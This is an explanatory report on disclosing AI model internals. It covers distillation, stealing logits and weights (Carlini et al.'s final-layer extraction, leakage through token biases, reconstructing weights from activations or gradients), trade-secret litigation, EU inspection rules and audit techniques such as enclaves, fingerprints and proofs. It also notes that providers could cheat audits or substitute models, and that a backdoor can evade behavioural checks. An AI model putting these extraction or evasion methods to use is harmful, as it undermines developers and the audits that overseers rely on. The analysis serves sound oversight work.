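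The NSA, CISA and FBI made broader accusations in September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They also named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, and concluded that distillation significantly shortens development and reduces its cost. They alleged that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. If that is right, Harvey's savings depend partly on text generated by Fable.

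Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and records of requests show what those companies collected but not how much their models improved. The campaigns relied on text that ordinary customers can get, so refusing to show internals to auditors would not have stopped them.

### Why logits reveal more than text

Text shows only the token that the software picked at each step, while logits show how the model scored every possible token. In the earlier example with three possible tokens, the probabilities were 84%, 11% and 4%. A rival who saw only the text would have to repeat the prompt about 1,000 times to estimate the 11% to within roughly one percentage point, but could calculate it exactly from a single list of logits. A student model can therefore learn from the probabilities of the other tokens as well as from the token that was picked. Logits are harder to use than text, though,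 when the student splits text into different tokens, because the two models' tokens don't match one for one.

Logits also reveal information about the model's design. Llama 3.3 70B computes its 128,000 logits from only 8,192 activations, so the logits can't all vary independently. Suppose a tiny model has two final activations, p and q, and a vocabulary of three tokens with the logits p, q and p + q. Someone who sees enough lists of logits will notice that the third is always the sum of the other two and conclude that the model's final layer is only two numbers wide. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers call this limit on the logits the softmax bottleneck.

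Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, showed that the attack works on commercial models. With OpenAI's permission, they recovered the final layer of two of its older models, ada and babbage, for under $20, and confirmed that the models' widths were 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the width of gpt-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI confirmed but asked them not to publish, and estimated that recovering that model's final layer would cost under $2,000. The recovered layers were almost exact, apart from a change of coordinates that doesn't affect the outputs.

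A model's width gives a rival a rough idea of its total size, which developers often keep secret. The final layer itself is less useful. In Llama 3.3 70B, it would contain about 1.05 billion weights, or 1.5% of the model. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning this layer and no obvious way to extend the method to the layers below.

*The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) explains part of why a model's weights are hard to recover from its outputs. In one toy model, 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in a matrix below the final layer could change without affecting any output, so no number of logits could determine them. This gives developers limited protection, because a rival could use any set of weights that produces the same outputs. Developers are better protected by the difficulty of finding any such set for a large model, which has many nonlinear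 layers.

Carlini and colleagues warned the affected providers before they published. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the method or make it more expensive. In 2023, OpenAI had already removed an option that let users see the probabilities of tokens in their own prompts.

Partial restrictions still let some information through. *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) found that in models that answer questions about images, the few highest logits can reveal details of an image unrelated to the question. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) showed on open models that an interface that returns only tokens can still leak logits if users can adjust how likely particular tokens are.

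Restrictions on logits also affect people who aren't competitors, such as a novelist who needs token probabilities to check whether a model has memorised a book.

### When activations amount to weights

A model computes its logits from its last activations, so those activations contain at least as much information as the logits. But they are awkward for a rival to use for distillation, because its own model probably has a different width and number of layers. The value of activations depends mainly on how many a developer discloses.

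Activations from one layer, which are all that a probe or a natural language autoencoder reads, reveal little about the weights of the other layers. A complete recording from inside every layer would be much more valuable because it would show the input and output of each multiplication, and someone with enough of these pairs can solve for the weights. The widest multiplications in Llama 3.3 70B take 28,672 inputs, so in principle about 28,700 sufficiently varied tokens, or 29 prompts of 1,000 tokens each, would be enough to determine most of the model's weights. Rounding errors and similarities between tokens would raise the number, perhaps by a lot. Even so, a developer who agreed to such a recording might disclose its model without sending the weights file.

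### How an explanation can give away a small model

The same kind of arithmetic makes explanations of small models risky. Suppose a lender adds up 20 inputs, each multiplied by a coefficient, plus a constant c:

score = c + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀

The gradient of the score with respect to an input is that input's coefficient, which is the same for every applicant. One gradient explanation therefore reveals all 20 coefficients, and a rival can then work out the constant from that applicant's data and score. A rival that saw only scores would need those of 21 different applicants to find all 21 numbers.

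A list of contributions can reveal just as much. In the earlier example with three inputs, the refused applicant's list was +1.0 for an income of €2,000, −1.0 for one missed payment and +0.6 for three years at the same address. Dividing each contribution by its input (with income in thousands) gives 0.5, −1 and 0.2, which are all the coefficients in the lender's formula. If an applicant had no missed payments, that contribution would be zero whatever the coefficient for missed payments was, so a rival would need a second letter to work it out.

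Counterfactual explanations reveal less. "With an income of €2,800, we would have accepted you" identifies one point on the boundary between acceptance and refusal. Someone who saw only the lender's decisions, but knew the required income was between €2,000 and €4,000, could find it to within €100 with five test applications.

Networks with hidden units can leak in the same way. In the phone company's toy network, the gradients for someone with an income of 4 and no missed payments are 1.5 for income and −1.5 for missed payments, because only a is above zero. For someone with no income and four missed payments, only b is above zero, and the gradients are 0.5 and −2. A rival who knows how the network is laid out can combine these four numbers:

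score = max(0, 1.5 × income − 1.5 × missed) − max(0, 2 × missed − 0.5 × income)

This gives every applicant the same score as the original network. The rival still wouldn't know the six original weights, because rescaling them leaves the scores unchanged, but it wouldn't need them to reproduce the scores.

Milli and colleagues established a general version of this result in 2019. As Carlini and colleagues summarise it, anyone who can calculate the gradients of a two-layer network with max(0, …) steps can build an almost exact copy. In 2020, Jagielski and colleagues found that an outsider can instead estimate the gradients from the network's outputs. Later researchers extended the approach to deeper networks.

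For small models, an explanation mostly saves a rival some queries, which matters when queries are scarce. A lender can't easily send a credit agency 21 invented applicants, but it could ask new customers to bring the explanations they received elsewhere. Even if it copied the formula this way, it would lack the repayment records needed to update it.

None of these methods works on a commercial language model. Carlini and colleagues point out that such models are far larger, contain attention and other steps that the methods can't handle, and return numbers with limited precision. Their inputs are also tokens, which an attacker can't change by the tiny amounts needed to estimate a gradient.

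### What rivals and auditors each need

A copy of the weights file is very useful to a rival but adds little for an auditor who can already run and modify the model on the developer's servers. Logits for millions of ordinary prompts also help a rival more than an auditor. A rival can use them for distillation, whereas the white-box tools in AuditBench that read activations used only 50 prompts. Rivals want reasoning traces in which the model solves many difficult problems well, while an auditor mainly needs traces from cases in which the model may have misbehaved.

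The results of a targeted experiment are more useful to an auditor than to a competitor. A regulator could learn a lot from how a little extra training changes a model's test scores, as in the UK AI Security Institute's game, but a competitor couldn't build anything with those scores. The same is true of a credit score that falls when only the postcode changes, or an answer that changes when an investigator overwrites one activation.

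Training data is a harder case because both auditors and competitors want it. Searching it helped auditors find the cause of a hidden objective and of a secret loyalty, but a competitor that already has a good model could use the same data to train its next one.

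## How courts weigh trade secrets against disclosure

Companies often respond to a demand for weights or training data by calling the material a trade secret. They are frequently right, since rivals could use it. But trade secret law mainly protects companies against theft and breaches of confidence, and courts in Europe and the United States have only begun to decide whether it also lets them refuse a lawful request.

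### What counts as a trade secret

The EU's definition comes from Directive 2016/943, which the Court of Justice quotes in its judgment on CK's phone contract. Information is a trade secret if it meets three conditions:

- People who normally deal with this kind of information don't generally know it and can't readily get it.
- It has commercial value because it is secret.
- Whoever lawfully controls it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

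American law is similar. According to *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), a filing by Elon Musk's AI company, federal and California law both protect information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner has tried to keep secret. Both the EU and the United States allow reverse engineering, so a rival that works out a model's width from logits available to any paying customer probably hasn't stolen a secret, though the provider's terms of use may forbid the attempt.

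Weights that a developer keeps on its own servers easily meet the test. A company in court must also identify its secret precisely, which is often a problem. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, an analysis by the American law firm Beck Reed Riden, cites the scholar John Villasenor's point that a company can't admit it is unsure how its algorithm works and then claim whatever the algorithm does as a secret. But a developer can identify a weights file down to the last digit without understanding any of it. Once the developer publishes the file, as Meta did with Llama 3.3, it is no longer a secret.

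Textbooks describe the attention and feed-forward steps in a model's architecture, so those steps are not trade secrets, but an unpublished design choice that makes a model cheaper to train could be one. The law firm Beck Reed Riden counts novel architecture choices as protectable, along with non-public source code and proprietary training data, but notes that companies tend to claim too much as trade secrets.

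Much training data comes from public websites, so the secret is usually which sources the developer selected. xAI gives the example of a developer building a model for lawyers. Most developers would collect rulings from the courts' websites, but one that also used less obvious sources might get a better model. Under the EU definition, a combination can be secret even if every part of it is public.

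The activations from one conversation would be worth little to a rival, so a company would struggle to show that their secrecy makes them valuable. It could more easily show this for a complete recording of every layer over many prompts, because a rival might be able to calculate the weights from it.

An explanation stops being secret when a company sends it to a customer who is free to show it to anyone. The company can still object that the explanation would give away its model. This objection is strongest for simple models, because one list of how much each factor contributed to a decision can reveal a lender's entire formula. A sentence about a large neural network reveals almost nothing about its weights, so companies with the most complicated models have the weakest grounds for withholding an explanation in words.

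### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their websites. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the twelve topics the summary must cover, including the sources or owners of the data, the number of data points, and whether the data contains copyrighted or personal material. OpenAI's summary names broad groups, such as public material, data from partners and synthetic data. An illustrator could not use it to find out whether OpenAI had trained on a particular drawing.

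xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025 and posted a limited summary the next day. It argued that the sources and sizes of its datasets, and its methods of cleaning them, are trade secrets. The Takings Clause of the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without compensation, and AB 2013 offers none.

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court accepted that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause. Monsanto had given the government safety data about its pesticides. The Court decided that disclosing data submitted between 1972 and 1978 could be a taking, because the law at the time promised to keep trade secrets confidential. Data submitted after Congress changed the law had no such protection, since Monsanto knew by then that the government might disclose it.

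xAI's bolder claim is that AB 2013 takes its property outright, because the main right of someone who owns a secret is to keep others from learning it, and publication ends that right. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, doubts this will work and knows of no case in which anyone has won such a claim over trade secrets. A summary may also leave the valuable part out. A developer can disclose that it filters its data without revealing the rule it uses.

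xAI's more conventional claim is that the law interferes with its property so severely that it amounts to a taking. To decide this, a court weighs the economic damage, the purpose of the government's action, and whether the company could reasonably have expected to keep the information private when it invested. xAI argues that rivals would use the details to fill gaps in their own data, while consumers care more about how well a model performs. Hattingh replies that the data's sources can point to a model's biases, and that its dates can show where the model's answers may be outdated. Hattingh concedes, however, that the public's interest in this information is less obvious than its interest in food ingredients, and that disclosure to a regulator might satisfy part of it.

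Under the reasoning in *Monsanto*, xAI can more easily defend relying on an expectation of secrecy for Grok-1 and Grok-2 than for Grok-3 and Grok-4. California enacted AB 2013 in September 2024, after xAI had released the first two models but before it released the others, and the law covers models released since 2022. When xAI released Grok-4 in July 2025, it had known for ten months that it would have to publish a summary.

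Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law on 4 March 2026. According to PPC Land (2026), he accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets, but found that xAI had mostly described the industry instead of its own practices. xAI acknowledged in its complaint that many companies' datasets overlap, and did not allege that its own were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. Jones Walker, a law firm, calls the trade secret argument the most intuitive of xAI's claims but the weakest on the current record, and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted summaries without apparent difficulty.

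xAI came closer with its argument that the law violates free speech by forcing it to publish statements about its product. PPC Land reports that the judge saw a "distinct possibility" that this would succeed, which is less than the likelihood xAI had to show. The judge treated the summaries as commercial speech, which the state can regulate with less justification than other speech. California defended this view on appeal, arguing that the summaries help consumers choose between models, which its brief called "classic commercial speech" (MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026)).

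Several organisations filed briefs in support of the law. The Knight Institute argued that courts should apply a relaxed standard to laws that promote accurate information about commercial products (*xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). xAI replied that even a partial account of its sources could reveal to rivals which data to collect. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI. The law remains in force, and the lower court has paused its proceedings until the appeal is over.

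CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) points out that AB 2013 does not require developers to publish weights or source code, so xAI's case is relevant to internals only by analogy. A developer ordered to publish its weights could easily avoid xAI's mistake by pointing to a specific file that no competitor has, and it would probably have a much stronger takings claim than xAI does. An order to show the same file to a regulator who must keep it confidential would be easier to defend, since the developer could still keep rivals from using it.

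Lawmakers can also avoid the conflict by exempting trade secrets, as California and New York did in their laws on catastrophic risks from AI, SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Hattingh expects such laws to survive a legal challenge more easily but warns that the exemption creates new problems. One obvious problem is that the company decides first what counts as a secret, and outsiders can't tell whether it decided honestly.

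### When the secret has to go to a judge

A company that describes its secret vaguely may lose its case, as xAI did, but describing it precisely in public gives the secret away. Courts usually avoid this problem by examining the material in private. In CK's case, the Court of Justice required this review when a company relies on secrecy to limit its answer to a GDPR request.

Dun & Bradstreet Austria argued that a trade secret excused it from giving CK more than it had already sent. Austrian law supported this position, generally denying people access to their data if that would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court of Justice ruled that such a general exclusion is incompatible with the GDPR. The interests must be weighed in each case, and a member state cannot fix the outcome in advance.

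A company that believes answering a person's request would reveal a trade secret, or other people's personal data, must now give the contested material to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person receives. It may order full or partial disclosure, but no more than the person needs for an effective remedy. Where possible, it should choose a way of informing the person that does not infringe anyone else's rights. Secrecy can limit the answer, but it should not lead to a refusal to provide any information.

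The Vienna court had asked what CK should receive if only a judge saw the trade secret, and had suggested a minimum that included the input data, the parameters and their influence on her rating. The Court of Justice did not adopt that list, and it did not explain how CK could challenge a judge's findings about a document she was not allowed to read.

The trade secrets directive addresses that problem by letting courts restrict documents and hearings to a small group and publish a redacted judgment. The group must include at least one individual from each party, along with the parties' lawyers, and everyone in it normally has to keep the secret after the case ends. CK would have seen the formula under those rules. However, they apply to disputes over the theft or misuse of trade secrets, so a court hearing a GDPR request can't assume they cover its case.

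### What a judge can do with a neural network

To weigh these interests, the judge has to understand what each possible disclosure would reveal. The Vienna court appointed an expert for this, even though the case involved only a credit score.

The phone company's toy network shows the choice on a small scale. It rejected an applicant with an income of 4 and two missed payments, who scored 1 when the company required 3. Suppose the company gives the judge the six weights and claims that they are secret. The judge could order any of these disclosures:

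| What the applicant receives | What the applicant can do with it | What a rival could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| All six weights, with the network's layout | Calculate the score for any income and number of missed payments | The whole model |
| The gradients (+2 for income, −3.5 for missed payments) | Estimate the effect of small changes | How the model behaves near this applicant |
| "With one missed payment fewer, you would have scored 4.5 and we would have accepted you" | Dispute a missed payment, knowing that it decided the case | One more score |

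The sentence is probably enough for this applicant, and disclosing it does the company almost no harm. The judge can check it by running the network with one missed payment. But a company can choose a true sentence that distracts from the entry most worth disputing, so the judge or the expert should decide which changes to test.

With a larger model, the expert must also confirm that the company supplied the right version. A simple first test is to enter the applicant's original data and see whether the model returns the original score. This is especially important in a case like CK's, where the score contradicted the refusal.

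An expert examination could easily cost more than years of payments on a €10-a-month contract, so it makes more sense for a data protection authority to examine a widely used model once and rely on the findings in later complaints. The GDPR already lets authorities demand all the information they need for their work and binds their staff to secrecy.

### A price for withholding evidence in product cases

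The EU's new directive on defective products makes it riskier to withhold evidence. The directive treats software as a product and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim for injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that they don't use professionally. Someone who was merely refused a loan or a phone contract would have to rely on other laws.

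Suppose an app recommends far too much insulin and a user ends up in hospital. Under Article 9, the user has to present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, perhaps hospital records and a screenshot of the recommendation. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it has. The order must be necessary and proportionate. The court also has to take trade secrets into account and can impose confidentiality measures.

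The court can also require the manufacturer to present its evidence in an easily accessible and understandable way, if the cost and effort are proportionate. A file of weights would not meet this requirement. Under one of the directive's recitals, which guide its interpretation, evidence includes documents the defendant has to create by compiling or classifying material it already has. A table of the app's past recommendations would qualify. It is less clear whether a court could use the rule to make the manufacturer run new experiments, such as feeding the model altered blood-sugar readings.

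If the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the app was defective. The manufacturer can try to prove otherwise, and the user still has to show that the defect caused the injury. Even with disclosure, the user may find it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the causal link, particularly because of technical complexity. In that case, if the user can show that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court must presume whichever of the two the user can't reasonably prove, or both.

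These rules effectively let a manufacturer pay to keep its secrets. A manufacturer facing a €50,000 claim might accept the presumption and probably pay, rather than show its weights to the other side's expert. The injured user would get compensation, but nobody outside the company would learn whether the same fault threatened other users.

The duty is also limited to evidence the defendant has, so a manufacturer that did not record the app's activations has none to hand over.

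### What experts found in forensic software

Criminal courts have dealt with secret software for longer, because some laboratories use it to interpret DNA evidence. When a sample contains DNA from several people, the software estimates how much more likely the evidence is if the suspect is one of them than if an unknown person is instead.

In *State v. Pickett* (2021), prosecutors in a New Jersey murder case relied on a program called TrueAllele, which has about 170,000 lines of source code. Its developer, Cybergenetics, regarded the code as a trade secret. An appeals court ordered that the defence have access under a protective order, which limits who may see the code and what they may do with it.

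In 2016, a federal judge gave the defence access to the code of the Forensic Statistical Tool, a program that New York City's medical examiner had written. The defence's expert, Nathaniel Adams, found a function that left some genetic data out of the calculation. The laboratory had not disclosed this function in its descriptions of the method, so the program differed from the one courts had heard about. The discovery did not prove that any particular result was wrong. The laboratory stood by the program's results but stopped using it for new cases in 2017.

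These cases are good precedents for inspecting the ordinary code around a neural network. Such an inspection can catch mistakes like the indexing bug that Peng and Jagadeesan Nair found in an electricity-grid model's preprocessing.

An expert could read the New York function, which a programmer wrote for a purpose, and compare it with the laboratory's description. A model's weights can't be checked this way. Training produced the 70 billion weights of Llama 3.3 70B, and none of them can be read as a rule such as "leave out these data". To find out whether a network ignores some of its inputs, an expert has to change those inputs and see whether the results change.

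An order modelled on *Pickett* should therefore give experts the right to run experiments on the model, and should name the weights, since "source code" may not include them. Criminal defendants have more at stake than most people who dispute an automated decision, so courts may be less willing to order such a thorough inspection in a civil case.

### Inspections in lawsuits between companies and authors

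Disputes over inspection in American copyright cases have mostly concerned training data. xAI cites a September 2024 order in *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a case brought by authors, as proof that courts treat such data as a trade secret. But the same order set terms for the plaintiffs to inspect OpenAI's data, including a secure room and a computer without internet access, so it is also evidence that secrecy doesn't rule out inspection.

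An inspection can miss material that the developer never lists. In a September 2026 hearing, a California judge doubted that Meta had identified every magazine it used to train its AI. Meta had listed nine issues from a 17-year period, which the judge called "rather fanciful", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*.

Access to the model's weights could help to check such a list, because the memorisation test that researchers used on novels would also work on passages from unlisted issues. A negative result would prove little, though, and a positive one could mean that the model was trained on a copy of the text from elsewhere. The magazine's owner could run this test without a court order on a model with published weights, such as Llama 3.3.

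Internals can also matter when one developer accuses another of using its trade secrets. xAI sued OpenAI after eight xAI employees left to join it. Two of them had allegedly copied source code or other confidential material. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI itself had acquired or used any of that material. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that she dismissed an amended complaint in June and did not allow xAI to file another.

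The case ended before xAI had to prove that stolen material had influenced a model. Beck Reed Riden thinks proving this might be impossible without deep access to the defendant's systems, training data, weights and development history. Outsiders can sometimes find circumstantial evidence. In *WeRide v. Huang*, an earlier case about self-driving cars, a former WeRide executive's new company demonstrated advanced driving abilities ten weeks after he left. WeRide's expert testified that nobody could have developed them independently in that time, and the court temporarily barred the new company from using the disputed technology. Rapid progress is weaker evidence in AI, where many companies release improved models every few months.

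The weights on Beck Reed Riden's list are useful mainly if the accusation is that someone copied them. An expert could then compare the two files, as the researchers in the dispute over Upstage's Solar model did. If the stolen secret is a training method or a piece of code, the finished weights are unlikely to show where it came from, because a developer could have arrived at a similar model without it. Dated records of code changes and experiments would be much better evidence, and a court could order the defendant to produce them without giving its model to a direct competitor's expert.

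## How to design access for different recipients

Courts deal with disclosure one dispute at a time, usually after something has gone wrong. A regulator or developer can decide in advance who may examine a model, how they may examine it, and what they may tell others. Ideally, each recipient gets enough information to answer their question and little that a competitor could use.

### The EU's inspection power, step by step

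The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, usually begins an inspection under Article 92 of the AI Act by asking the provider for documents. If these are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself. It can also do so after its scientific panel of independent experts alerts it to an EU-wide risk. In either case, it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, according to the article on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk. Before asking for access, it may also question the provider about its internal tests and safeguards.

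The Commission's request must state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, and the fines for refusing. Those fines can reach €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's newsletter.

The European Commission's implementing regulation, adopted in July 2026 and in force since 10 August, covers the Commission's access to models for evaluation. Under Article 2, the Commission's decision must specify the technical means and components it wants. These can include a query interface, the source code, the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the "system state" during an interaction, which the Commission may inspect and modify. The Commission can ask for all the access the provider's own employees have, and more, as long as it suits the purpose of the evaluation.

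It can also set a minimum speed. Without one, a provider could technically grant access but allow only one query a minute, and 10,000 queries would take a week.

The regulation does not define "system state", so taking it to include activations is an interpretation. A provider could argue that the term covers only the surrounding service, such as the conversation history, hidden instructions and tools in use. The wider reading seems better because the same list includes the weights, and a developer's own researchers may already be able to read and overwrite activations. The Commission could avoid this argument if it specified in its decision which layers and tokens it wants activations for.

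Article 2 also lets the Commission have the provider switch off logging that would record the inspection. A provider that could see the test prompts might work out what the inspectors suspected and fix only that. But logs also help establish who leaked something, which is why Charnock and colleagues recommend them as a safeguard. The Commission could address both concerns by keeping its own log that the provider can't see.

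The AI Office could not order an inspection before 2 August 2026, so providers had no earlier examples to go by. WSGR Data Advisor found it difficult to predict how the office would use its powers. The office said it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and can use formal powers if a dialogue doesn't resolve its concerns, so a compulsory inspection looks like a last resort. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply with the underlying obligations.

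### Who inspects and who sees the file

The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation, choosing them through an open call, from a standing list, or directly from the scientific panel. To judge their independence, it must consider shared owners, managers, staff and resources, along with any contracts with the provider or another provider over at least the previous 12 months.

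This could be awkward, because groups with experience of the leading models often gained it by working with developers. The regulation doesn't automatically exclude these groups, but the Commission has to weigh their contracts with developers.

Experts must keep what they learn confidential and maintain adequate security throughout. The provider can object to an expert, and the Commission can end the appointment if the expert's independence or security comes into serious doubt.

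If the Commission is considering a fine, the provider can ask to see the file after it receives the preliminary findings. The provider gets the documents that the findings mention, with other companies' secrets removed. Its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally read the unredacted versions, but they may not share the contents with their client. Article 8 does not give this access to people the model has harmed.

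The Commission can require companies to mark their secrets, justify each claim and describe each redaction in non-confidential words. If a company doesn't, the Commission may treat the material as not secret. It can also disclose a genuine secret when there is an overriding interest in doing so, after giving the company a week to object. These rules make it risky for a company to mark everything confidential.

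### Two proposals for outside evaluators

The EU's rules require access to suit the purpose of the evaluation, but the regulation contains no scale for matching access to purpose. Two proposals from January 2026 offer such scales.

Charnock and colleagues combine access to the model, information about it and time into three levels:

- **Level 1** gives evaluators black-box access, including versions without refusal training, basic information such as the hidden instructions, and at least 20 working days. Charnock and colleagues suggest it for minor updates and low-risk models.
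- **Level 2** also lets evaluators train the model on their own examples, see token probabilities and read detailed descriptions of the developer's tests. It suits a model that is much more capable than its predecessor.
- **Level 3** adds the full internals, complete test reports, a breakdown of the training data and more time. It suits cases in which the decision to release a model depends on the results.

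The three ingredients can partly make up for one another. An evaluator who is short of time benefits from token probabilities, because estimating them from text takes many samples. But detailed documents are of little use to someone who has no time to read them.

Charnock and colleagues considered level 2 within reach of leading companies. They expected level 3 to give the most accurate results, but the evidence comes from open models because no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box methods on a closed one. White-box tools also gave mixed results in AuditBench, which is a reason for caution.

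In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) start from the conclusion an audit should support. Their four levels apply to the whole company, including models it uses only internally. The costs are their own rough estimates.

| Level of assurance | What the auditor gets | What the audit can establish | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks or months with queries, logits and some documents | Standard tests found no sign of a particular dangerous ability | Gaps between documents and practice, or any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
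| 2, moderate | Several months with some internals, test logs and staff interviews | The company's own test results hold up, and it followed its release rules | Problems outside the areas sampled, or sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years with full internals, training data and internal messages | The company carried out no large training run in secret | Tampering with the monitoring equipment, or collusion | Several million dollars a year |
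| 4, very high | Continuous monitoring, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | The company kept to agreed limits, even if it was trying to cheat | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

The higher levels depend at least as much on company records and protection against deception as on internals. An auditor who had only a model's complete weights could not tell whether the company had secretly trained a second model. To find out, the auditor would have to account for how the company had used its computing power.

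Brundage and colleagues judged the first level achievable when they wrote, and expected the second by mid-2026 if companies invested in it. They thought the third and fourth might become feasible during 2027, but were quite uncertain.

They also borrow two arrangements from company mergers. A **clean room** is an isolated place or computer system where outsiders can study confidential material without taking it away. A **clean team** is a group that may see the material but takes no part in decisions where the knowledge would create a conflict of interest. In an AI audit, a clean-team rule could bar someone who has studied one developer's unpublished design from advising a rival on its next model.

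Payment is harder to arrange. An auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason to avoid findings that might lose it the next contract, even if the fee doesn't depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues want alternatives to this model, and at their third level, someone other than the audited company has to pay.

### Answers that leave the model where it is

A recipient who wants to know whether a score changes with an applicant's postcode needs only a test result and doesn't have to be given the weights. Several methods can produce that result, and they differ in cost and in how much the recipient has to take on trust.

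The simplest option is to **run the test at the provider**, on its premises or through an interface to its servers. The evaluators choose the inputs and read the results. They still have to trust that the provider has connected them to the right model and that its software reports what the model computed. If the provider can watch, they also have to trust it not to adapt to their tests. The main burdens are staff time on both sides and security measures such as monitored laptops, escorts and accounts that expire.

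Having the provider run the test and publish the results takes fewer resources. Peng and Jagadeesan Nair suggest this for companies that want to keep the weights of their electricity-grid models private. The company would run the public tests internally and release a signed or hashed record of the results, including failures and tests that did not apply.

A hash is a short fingerprint that a standard program calculates from a file. Changing a single digit of the file changes the fingerprint completely. A digital signature shows who issued a record and that nobody has altered it since. Neither shows that the results are true, because a company can sign a false result, or run a test ten times and publish only the best run.

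An auditor can make cheating harder by requiring the company to publish a fingerprint of its model before the auditor chooses the tests. The company runs the tests, and the auditor then repeats a random sample of them under supervision. If the company falsified 5% of a long list of results, repeating 60 tests would catch at least one false result about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰).

For a very small model, even the fingerprint can reveal the weights. Suppose a rival knows the layout of the phone company's toy network and that each of its six weights lies between −5 and 5, with one decimal place. There are about a trillion possible files, few enough for a computer to calculate every fingerprint and find the one that matches. The company can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before calculating the fingerprint. A model with 70 billion weights doesn't need this protection,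 because it has far too many possible files to guess.

A **secure enclave** reduces the need for the provider and the auditor to trust each other. It is a protected area of a processor whose contents the machine's owner can't read. The provider loads the encrypted weights, and the auditor loads the encrypted tests. A program that both have approved releases only the agreed results, so neither side sees what the other loaded. The chip also issues a signed statement of which program it is running.

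Both sides still have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the program, and the auditor has to trust that the provider loaded the right weights. A very suspicious auditor would want further checks, such as taking sample chips apart to look for tampering, which Brundage and colleagues include in their fourth level. They report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried evaluations in enclaves on H100 chips, but only with small systems that were not in commercial use. Charnock and colleagues add that enclaves still need all parties online at the same time.

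A **cryptographic proof** removes the need to trust the provider's hardware. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced a prototype called FlashProve. The provider first commits to a model, which works like publishing its fingerprint, and can then attach a proof to each reply showing that the committed model produced it. Each proof is a zkSNARK, a short proof that lets someone verify a calculation without learning its secret inputs, in this case the weights.

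The customer now has to trust only the mathematics and the software that checks the proof. But Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the computational overhead at 70 to 95 times, which is far too much for every message in a chat service.

Random checks might make the proofs affordable. If the provider had to prove one reply in 1,000, its computing costs would rise by about 7% to 10%. A provider that secretly used a cheaper model for 1% of a million replies would face about 1,000 checks and almost certainly get caught. This only works if the provider can't know which replies it will have to prove until it has sent them, and if it keeps what it needs to produce the proofs.

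A proof also doesn't show whether the model is safe or its answer is correct, because it would prove just as certainly that a biased model had produced a biased reply.

### Whether the inspected model is the one people use

All of these methods can give a correct answer about the wrong model. This can happen innocently, because developers often keep changing a model until its release. Charnock and colleagues warn that the version evaluators receive may differ too much from the final one. A provider might also cheat. Anthropic gives the example of a service that passes users' prompts on to AI models and secretly substitutes a cheaper one. Users can't reliably detect this from the replies, which may still be very good.

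If the company provides fingerprints of the file under inspection and the file on its public servers, an auditor can compare them. A match is very strong evidence that the files are identical. But the auditor still needs evidence that the servers use that file, which could come from an enclave's signed statement, a proof like FlashProve's or an unannounced visit.

Fingerprints that don't match are harder to interpret. A company may round the weights to save memory before it offers a model to the public. Rounding changes the fingerprint completely but may barely affect the answers.

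Brundage and colleagues' second level therefore includes statistical signatures, which compare the behavior of the inspected model and the public one. Suppose the inspected model gives one next token a probability of 84%. The auditor sends the same prompt to the public service repeatedly and counts how often the token appears. If the public model's true probability is 80%, the auditor would need about 760 samples for the gap of four percentage points to be three times the typical sampling error. With access to both models' logits, the auditor would see the difference after one prompt.

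Such signatures are good at exposing a cheaper substitute, whose outputs will differ on many prompts, but poor at exposing a backdoor, because the auditor probably won't type the trigger. Fingerprints and proofs don't have this weakness because they depend on the weights, not on the auditor's prompts.

A commitment should cover more than the weights, because a provider could keep the same weights and still change the service by editing its hidden instructions, safety filters or documents.

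An audit certificate also needs an expiry date. Brundage and colleagues propose that certificates list the conditions they depend on, such as the model version and safety settings, and that the auditor downgrade a certificate when one of those conditions changes. An applicant or customer could then see whether the audit still applied to the current system.

### One assessment with several readers

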